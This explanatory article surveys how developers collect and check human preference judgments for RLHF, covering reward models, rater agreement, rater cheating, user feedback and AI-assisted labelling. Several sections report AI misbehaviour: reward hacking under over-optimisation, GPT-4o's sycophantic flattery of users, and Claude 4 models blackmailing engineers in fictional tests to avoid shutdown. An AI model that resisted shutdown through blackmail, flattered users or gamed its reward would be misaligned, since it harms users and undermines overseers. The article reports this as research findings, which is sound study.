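# Gathering large numbers of high-quality human judgments about AI behaviour for training

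## Ngo's question and how human judgments train a model

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human judgments. People read a model's outputs and pick the better one, and training makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses large numbers of these judgments, and mistakes in them carry over into the model. In October 2019 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, a list of 30 open questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One is how researchers can best "gather huge numbers of human judgments about potential AI behaviour" and ensure the data is good.

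Ngo thought that all 30 questions would probably need expertise from outside AI. He listed this one under solving safety problems and wrote nothing more about it. The judgments must be both numerous and high in quality, but these requirements conflict because the cheapest way to get a million judgments is to hurry the people who make them. The word "potential" in the question means that people must also judge what an AI might do, including behaviour that has not yet turned up in use, so records of customer satisfaction are not enough.

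The basic technique was two years old by then. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human choices between pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors received one or two sentences of instructions and typically took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari agents used 5,500 choices per game, with more mixed results. The researchers also used 900 choices, made in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips without having to write down what a good backflip is. They estimated that 5,000 choices cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

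Those judgments were easy, though, because anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that nobody knew how well people would answer harder questions, where bias, missing expertise or lack of time could make their answers unreliable. They wrote that only experiments on human judges could settle this, and that the experiments need not wait for better AI because people could play the AI's part. They roughly estimated that aligning an AGI might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions.

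### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers assemble prompts that represent the tasks the model should do well.
2. The model writes two or more candidate outputs for each prompt.
3. Raters, the people who judge the outputs, say which candidate is best. Each such choice is a comparison. Where several raters judge the same candidates, an aggregation rule turns their answers into one label or a distribution.
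4. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any output a score that predicts what raters would choose.
5. The first model writes fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Raters compare outputs instead of marking them out of ten because people have trouble giving consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, a month before Ngo's post. They showed raters four candidates at a time to get more information from each reading of a long prompt.

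Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores predict an even split. If A leads by 1, the formula predicts that raters will prefer it 73% of the time, and if A leads by 2, 88%. Conversely, if four out of five raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln 4, about 1.39. Lambert points out that only gaps matter, since adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P(the chosen output wins). This is 0.31 when the chosen output leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1, so confident mistakes are penalized most.

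The formula treats a four-to-one split as a moderate difference in quality, whether all five raters were unsure or one wanted something different from the other four. It also implies that errors disappear as the difference in quality grows, but tired contractors make mistakes even when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

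A reward model can score far more outputs than people can judge. It starts out as a copy of a language model, so it can respond to the content of new text, and each score takes a little computing rather than a person's attention. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human choices to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style, and the reward model scored two million outputs during training, or 400 for every human choice. People preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. This goes some way towards covering Ngo's "potential" behaviour, since the scores extend to outputs that no rater has seen, but it doesn't establish how far those scores can be trusted.

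### Training against an imperfect score

A reward model is most accurate on outputs like those it learned from, and training changes the outputs. A 2026 statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains that good predictions on the distribution of outputs that raters compared do not guarantee good predictions on the distribution that training produces. The errors can be simple. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had come to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, and training a model to raise that score favours apologies even when there is nothing to apologise for.

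A toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) isolates the mechanism. A model can answer a prompt in three ways. Two of the answers are ordinary, each with a 49% chance of appearing, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and is the worst, at 0.4, but it has some feature that the reward model mistakes for merit. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% this spurious feature. Suppose that the third answer has the feature in full and the others lack it. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. A developer who tested this reward model on ordinary answers would find nothing wrong with it, because it ranks them correctly. Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, where a smaller λ means harder training:

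| Training | Share of the third answer | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Hard (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward climbs all the way down the table. True acceptability improves and then collapses.

The same pattern appears in real training runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on a model trained with rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer contains. On medical questions unlike those in training, the more trusted "gold" score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower after 600 steps, while the score standing in for it rose to 72%. In a matching experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Researchers had earlier measured this pattern, called over-optimisation, in reward models trained on comparisons, and the survey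 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it across training methods and model sizes.

Developers have two main defences. One is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts away from its starting point, which amounts to keeping λ large. The other is to keep collecting human judgments during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Fresh comparisons during training prevented this kind of failure. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, raters preferred the version trained with continuing collection 71% of the time. Continuing collection made no difference on the simpler style tasks. So the number of judgments a developer needs depends on the task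 and on how far training moves the model, and a large set of old comparisons is a poor substitute for new ones.

Lambert goes further and calls over-optimisation unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model. Partly for that reason, developers now train on mathematics and code with rewards that a program can check, and RLHF is one of several training stages. They still rely on human judgment for qualities that no program can verify, such as tone, helpfulness and tact, although raters are most likely to differ on these.

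### Measuring agreement

The commonest check on a set of judgments is whether raters give the same answers. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who toss coins over a two-way choice will agree half the time. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters agree on 80% of items and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. It depends heavily on the chance level. If two raters each call 90% of outputs harmless, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

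Ziegler and colleagues' figures show how hard the task can be even for the people who designed it. When choosing the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance (a kappa of roughly 0.47). They agreed with their contractors on 38% of the sentiment items and 46% of the summaries (kappas of about 0.17 and 0.28).

However, raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they may share the same shortcut. The researchers' summarising model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters were using copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

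### What makes a judgment good

Low agreement among raters suggests bad data only if they were all trying to answer the same question. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers seldom say which question that is. Coyne distinguishes three models of the raters' role, each of which implies a different standard of quality. In the extension model, raters extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. In the evidence model, they supply evidence about some fact. In the authority model, they have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

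Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a common painkiller, and the chatbot states how many tablets are dangerous. Ten raters judge whether the answer is harmful; seven say yes and three say no.

On the extension model, the question is whether the designers would call it harmful. The developer should recruit people who tend to judge as the designers do, test them on gold labels (carefully verified answers, which here come from the designers), and remove those who keep diverging. The majority answer can serve as the label, and the three dissenting answers are noise. The designers can overrule all ten raters if they disagree with them.

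On the evidence model, the choice of raters and the use of their answers depend on what the judgments are evidence of. If the question is whether such answers lead to injuries, the developer needs pharmacists and emergency doctors. Agreement among them is a fair check, since people judging the same fact should tend to agree, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives a mathematical reason for taking the majority answer. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. (If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time.) If the question is instead what the community regards as harmful, the developer needs a representative sample. The seven-to-three split is then the finding, and recording it only as "harmful" loses that information. The developer can't use kappa or the designers' gold labels to show that such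 a sample answered badly.

On the authority model, a randomly chosen, representative group of raters decides whether the system should give such answers at all. Testing the raters against the designers' views, or removing them for disagreeing with one another, would defeat the purpose. How to combine their votes becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is the natural default, though a minority that loses on every item may have a claim to extra weight.

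Authority is the least plausible of these, because a contractor has no obvious right to bind anyone. Coyne replies that a representative group can acquire that right if the developer consents, much as governments set up independent agencies that can rule against them. This works in principle, but such consent is seldom explicit, as Coyne grants, and a developer that writes the instructions, chooses the questions and can discard the answers has given up little control.

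This distinction affects how to interpret the kappas of 0.17 and 0.28 above. Ziegler and colleagues taught their contractors the task with about 100 comparisons of their own, which is extension, and by that standard the match was poor. If they had wanted to know what the public likes in a summary, the same kappas would not have counted against the contractors. Unclear instructions confuse these two aims. OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not make clear whose standard of harm applied. Coyne suspects that instructions like these partly explain why researchers so often report low agreement.

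Coyne proposes splitting the work. Experts would judge whether a dose is accurate, a representative sample would judge what counts as offensive, a body with real authority would handle political controversies, and the designers would use their own taste for tone. This requires several collection efforts instead of one, which costs more. Someone must also decide how much each quality should count when they conflict, and Coyne says that decision raises the same choice between extension, evidence and authority.

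## Collecting judgments in volume and checking them

Even a single collection effort is expensive, and early ones were small. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The same year, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Developers who need more judgments can hire more people, use the choices of ordinary users, or have AI models do most of the labelling, guided by a smaller number of human labels.

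### Paid raters

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA took the first route. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of the 13 languages other than English had to be fluent. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 models wrote the answers. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and gave a reason in one or two sentences. They could search the web but not use language models. An average item contained about 6,000 characters of conversation and answers, or roughly a thousand words, so it took far longer to judge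 than one of Christiano and colleagues' robot clips.

NVIDIA then dropped every pair for which any rater had said that neither answer was valid. For each remaining pair, it kept only the three ratings closest to each other and used their rounded average as the label, but it dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. This left 40,476 pairs with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where the weighting makes large disagreements count more than small ones.

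That figure overstates how well the raters agreed. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will match, so keeping the three closest choices always produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-step scale, and with only three raters it occurs only if the pair is dropped. If five raters give a pair 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second answer, the filter keeps 2, 2 and 1, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the second answer. Wang and colleagues partly credit the filtering for the high kappa. Whether a developer should drop disputed items at all depends on what the disagreement means. Better evidence for the data's quality is that reward models trained on it scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two tests of whether a reward model prefers the right answer, about 10 points above the previous best.

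Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer "better", while Translated's tended to rate the answers as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality.

Survey researchers have studied for decades how the design of a question affects the answers. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), a paper on what AI developers can learn from surveys, recommends plain wording and putting definitions inside the question, because few people open a link to look one up. It also describes an experiment in which raters checked tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, some answering both questions on one screen and others on two. Those with two screens flagged more of both, and models trained on their labels performed better. In another study, raters flagged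 fewer tweets as they went on, perhaps because they were bored or because earlier tweets had changed their idea of what was offensive. Showing items in random order spreads this effect evenly, but a developer can't do that while an algorithm is choosing each next item for its value to the model.

Some precautions, such as offering a "don't know" option, have little downside. When researchers gave half their raters this option, those raters used it in fewer than 3% of their answers, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Showing raters a suggested label speeds them up, but they may then accept it when it is wrong. Most of these experiments used short texts such as tweets. Comparing chatbot answers takes far more reading, which gives raters more reason to take shortcuts.

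Good task design also takes time that a developer can't easily buy. In 2022 two recent graduates spent about half a summer considering founding an organisation to collect human data for AI alignment research. They interviewed about 15 alignment researchers and dropped the idea, mainly because existing suppliers, especially Surge AI, already met most of the need and large laboratories were building their own teams. None of the interviewees clearly indicated that human data was their laboratory's main bottleneck. But one person at OpenAI estimated that the team behind WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, spent about 60% of its effort on collecting data. Researchers there found that improving the data took more of their own time, because they had to explain what they wanted and check what came back, and a new supplier could have removed only part of that work.

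The market has grown much larger since then. Mercor, one of the newer data companies, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The report follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. Her first project stopped without warning two days after she started, and nobody had told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. Her next job was grading chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the briefing, and she worked until she had to sleep. These are poor conditions for careful judgment, and a rater who doesn't know the client will struggle to apply the client's standards.

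Raters can also ask a chatbot to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for doing so. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* describes workers who turned to ChatGPT to help classify information. They were paid $3.50 for each successfully completed hour and often received nothing.

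It is hard to say how common this is. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that they believed a language model had written, and the rate was 60% among people with more than five years' experience. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, admitted using language models for open-ended questions. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

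These figures concern written answers. The rate for comparisons may be lower, since clicking on an answer takes less effort than consulting a chatbot, though not if the rater has to read a thousand words first. Cheating on comparisons is also harder to detect. The researchers in the survey mostly relied on a machine-like writing style or suspiciously fast completion, and a click leaves no writing to check. Requiring written reasons, as NVIDIA did, gives a checker something to examine, though a chatbot can write those too. If cheating is common, the developer pays human prices for AI labels, and agreement among raters partly measures how consistently the same chatbot answers.

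### Ordinary users

Chatbot users supply judgments for free, on questions they care about and often understand better than a contractor would. OpenAI, for example, sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better. But users don't have to read either answer, and developers can't test them against gold labels in the usual way because each user asks different questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from two different models, one of which is better on average. Let μ be the share of comparisons that the better model would win if everyone paid attention, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always judges properly. The probability that the user picks the better model's answer is then

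1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will pick the better model about 37 times in 50, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 about 27 times. A record of 50 choices therefore gives a fair indication of whether a user was paying attention, though a single choice does not. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from that record, uses these estimates to work out how attentiveness varies across users, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilise. The developer then discards the choices of the least attentive users.

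Cai and Li tested the method by training a model on the choices of simulated users, typically 400 users making 50 choices each. With μ at 0.74, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version from 60% to 64%. With perfect knowledge of who was attentive, it would have been 67%. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because careful and careless users then picked each model equally often. A reward model made the attentive users' choices, so these results don't establish how well the method works on real people. The filter will also remove the judgments of careful users with a minority taste for the weaker model's style, because these users will look inattentive.

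Even attentive users can reward the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

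The checks before release failed too. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, much the same signal used in training, so it was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with that signal. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later admitted that this was a mistake. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better target but takes longer to measure than a click.

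The obvious explanation is that people like flattery and their judgments train models to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using an AI grader to score how far each answer in three public sets of comparisons validated what the user had said. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the less validating one from the share in which it was the more validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses raters from five countries. In all three, the most common result was that the two answers were equally validating, and much of the preference for validation was for agreeing with users who were right.

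The datasets differ most where agreeing with the user does harm. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned against it by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who vote for whatever they like are doing a different task from raters asked to think about values. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison can't prove this explanation, but it is evidence against treating flattery as a fixed feature of human feedback. Preference data also doesn't account for all flattery. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Still, even a slight preference for flattery in the data may have a large effect, because reinforcement learning can amplify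 a small error in the reward.

### AI labels with a human core

Public datasets already contain tens of millions of comparisons, many with labels from language models, but the labels are unreliable. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a limited amount of human work to clean up 40 million of them. Their first stage ran as follows:

1. A language model writes notes on each comparison, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial it is, what a good answer needs and how to judge it. Human raters check and edit these notes for a small set of comparisons, then decide which answer is better. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They may consult AI assistants but must make the final decision themselves. Their decisions are the gold labels.
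2. The developers train a reward model on comparisons that language models have labelled, and test it against the gold labels.
3. For each gold comparison that the reward model gets wrong, a search program finds up to eight similar ones in the unverified pool. It finds fewer when the reward model is right: four if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 60%, and one if it gave 90%.
4. Several language models label the comparisons found in this way. Each sees similar gold comparisons with their human labels as examples and answers several times, and the developers combine the answers into one label.

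Eight rounds of this produced about a million comparisons. In the second stage, which needed no people, the reward model accepted the remaining comparisons whose existing labels matched its own preferences, and the language models judged the others. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provided a further check. The final dataset had 26 million comparisons. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on them averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

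In an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons produced no improvement over the project's initial reward model. About 290,000 curated ones were enough to beat the best earlier open model. Reversing the discarded labels and adding those comparisons back raised the final average to 88.6%, so many of those labels must have been wrong.

Liu and colleagues then looked at what each part of the first round contributed. Using language models alone to clean a batch of new comparisons added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, while human curation added 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved on their unaided work by 0.9 points, which is a useful gain for very little extra labour. In a separate test, the same raters worked in three different ways:

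| What the raters had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written notes and guidelines as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Search, AI assistants and the full procedure as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each way of working used a different batch of comparisons. Before the test, these batches had given results up to 0.6 points apart, so the 0.4-point gain from bare judgments may not be real. The 3.2-point gain is too large for differences between batches to explain. Coming from a person is therefore not enough to make a judgment worth much, and time spent equipping raters may help more than hiring additional ones.

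The best results came from letting raters use the tools that NVIDIA banned. Open use differs from secret use because the developer knows about it and the rater remains responsible for the answer. But Eckman and colleagues' warning about suggested labels also applies, because raters who start with AI-written notes may follow them too readily. This problem might not show up in the benchmarks, since several of them test facts, mathematics and code, where search and running the program help most, and they are less informative about tact or tone.

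All the gains above are scores on reward-model benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues found that improvements on one popular benchmark often failed to carry over to others. They also report good results from using their reward models to train other models, but they compared curation methods only by benchmark scores. Those comparisons cover only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process for each method would have taken too long. Human labels might matter less in later rounds, once the language models have plenty of good examples, or more, if the easy errors are gone.

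### Written principles

A large set of human comparisons can still miss the situations that matter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. In fictional tests, the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues largely blame gaps in the safety training. Most of the data meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. This data had been enough for chatbots, but it left out much of what Ngo called "potential" behaviour.

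Researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptations like those in the tests. When an AI judge selected the examples, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting them with the reward model from RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. The human comparisons used to train the reward model had not generalised far enough to make it useful here, even for filtering examples.

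Training on conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma worked much better. Claude wrote these conversations, then revised its own answers to fit the relevant part of its constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's long description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, and says that it plays "a crucial role" in training. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests did. Without the revision, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass these tests.

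For that dataset, people mainly wrote the principles and designed the process, while a model produced the examples in volume. This approach needs a model that can already apply the principles sensibly, and a mistake in the principles can affect every example. It has not made human feedback obsolete. Anthropic's current training combines documents about the constitution and examples of good answers with reinforcement learning in many settings, and Kutasov and colleagues still refer to a reward model for RLHF. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents, reported that OpenAI had people reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve its models in September 2026.

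Paid work is also moving from individual judgments towards written standards. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who spell out what makes a good financial analysis or advertisement, 凤凰网 reports. In Katya's cancelled project, which was of this kind, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, and each task took hours. A list of criteria can be used to grade many outputs, so it is worth checking far more thoroughly than a single comparison.

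## When raters disagree with each other or with themselves

People can read the same written standard and still give different answers. Suppose a user who has just lost her job asks a chatbot what to do, and five raters judge which of two replies is more helpful. Three choose a list of practical steps and two choose a reply that starts with sympathy. Some raters may have clicked without reading. Some may have taken "helpful" to mean informative while others took it to mean comforting. Some may have had no opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude, and picked a reply because they had to. Or all five may have understood the question and thought about it, but wanted different things from a chatbot.

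The votes look the same in every case, but each cause needs a different remedy:

| Cause | If the same rater judges the item again | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The answer often changes, even when one reply is plainly bad | Screen raters, allow more time, fix a confusing interface |
| Different readings of the criterion | The answer usually stays the same | Replace the broad word with specific questions, and interview raters about how they understood it |
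| No opinion | The answer often changes | Offer an "unsure" option, and drop the item or give it less weight |
| Different values | The answer usually stays the same | Keep the split, and recruit raters who represent the people affected |

NVIDIA's filter for HelpSteer3-Preference, which discards the ratings furthest from the rest, suits only the first of these. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives an example where it would do harm. A tweet criticised men who call their girlfriends insulting names. Three of five raters marked it as not offensive and two as offensive, apparently because some judged the writer's intention and others the words themselves. Nobody had told them which to judge, and a majority label would hide that.

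### Asking the same person twice

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many of them probably had no opinion to measure. Later researchers found that people often form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, so a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens in AI training data, and that developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

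Two public datasets include cases where one person scored two nearly identical items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, both on scales up to 100. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of the 683 pairs found in PRISM (20%) and 240 of the 673 found in PluriHarms (36%).

Both rates include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same reply text. The 673 PluriHarms cases come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. The other three pairs made the same request in different words, so they are a cleaner test. In these, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while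 ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average score for this pair was also 15 points higher for the first wording, so adding raters would not have removed the effect. For the other two pairs, individual raters' differences cancelled out and the averages were almost identical.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted by hand the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one in which a rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as opinions built on the spot. In one of these, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four were mistakes, such as giving 47 to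 a reply that only repeated the user's words, and one was a real but unsettled view.

These labels are interpretations. The researchers labelled all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of any preference someone might have about a greeting, but a slip of the hand would produce the same scores. They also sorted only repeats that differed by at least 15 points, so we can't tell from the 44 cases how often people give the same answer twice.

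Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency changes the verdicts. For each PluriHarms rater, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five, removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In a more detailed count, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half judged them, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did.

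This filter removes half the raters, and it may remove the wrong ones. A rater who finds some privacy prompts dangerous and others innocent will give varied scores within the theme, and may be more discerning than one who marks them all as harmful. Consistency also doesn't make the stricter verdict correct. If the raters represent the public, as in Coyne's authority model, researchers who remove the more lenient half change the decision without the right to do so.

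Developers have to repeat some items to find inconsistent raters. Recruiting a different kind of person won't solve the problem, because age, education, income, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. At 50 cents a judgment, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The researchers recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone answering at random but too few for fine distinctions. Repeats also can't detect raters who read the criterion differently, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass.

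Even a richer statistical model of raters' errors would need repeated items, because if each rater judges each item only once, no model can directly estimate whether they would give the same answer again. Christiano and colleagues assumed a fixed rate of random answers, and Cai and Li estimated each user's attentiveness. A more elaborate model could also estimate how strict each rater is and how difficult each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such modelling would not make this sorting unnecessary, because the kinds of response contain different information. An answer with no opinion behind it gives no information about the rater's values, while an answer that depends on the wording is still informative if the wording stays fixed. They add that inconsistent raters leaned towards leniency, whereas standard models assume that errors cancel out. This second argument is weaker than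 the first, because a model that estimates strictness can correct for such a lean.

Nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting raters in this way produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. For now, repeated items are more useful for finding bad questions than for deciding which raters to dismiss.

### How many raters an item needs

Condorcet's jury theorem supports taking a majority vote on matters of fact, but each extra rater adds less than the last. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the probability that at least three of them are right is

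10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ = 0.896.

Going from one rater to five therefore raises accuracy from 75% to 89.6%. Two more raters would raise it only to 92.9%.

Real raters often make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from combining their answers. In a fact-checking study discussed in the next section, combining answers raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. Suppose, for example, that a fifth of the items mislead every rater, and that each rater is right 93.75% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 75% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 79.8% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 80%.

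AI raters often make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models label the same sets of sentences and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. In smaller panels, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes improved the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

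Every extra rater on one item also uses up a judgment that could have gone to a new item. Suppose that a developer can afford B judgments and wants an average over many items, such as how often people prefer one model to another. Let a be the variance between items and b the variance between raters on the same item. With N items and K independent raters on each, the variance of the average is

(a + b/K)/N = (aK + b)/B,

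because N = B/K. This grows with K, so one rater per item is best. *Don't Label Twice* (2024), by Dorner and Hardt, favours new items in a related problem, comparing two systems that sort items into two classes. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the result needs a sufficiently large budget and particular assumptions.

The calculation changes if the developer wants to know how opinion divides on each item. If 70% of people would choose answer A, the share among K raters has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/K). This is about 20 percentage points with five raters and 6.5 with 50. Adding more items to the dataset does not reduce it.

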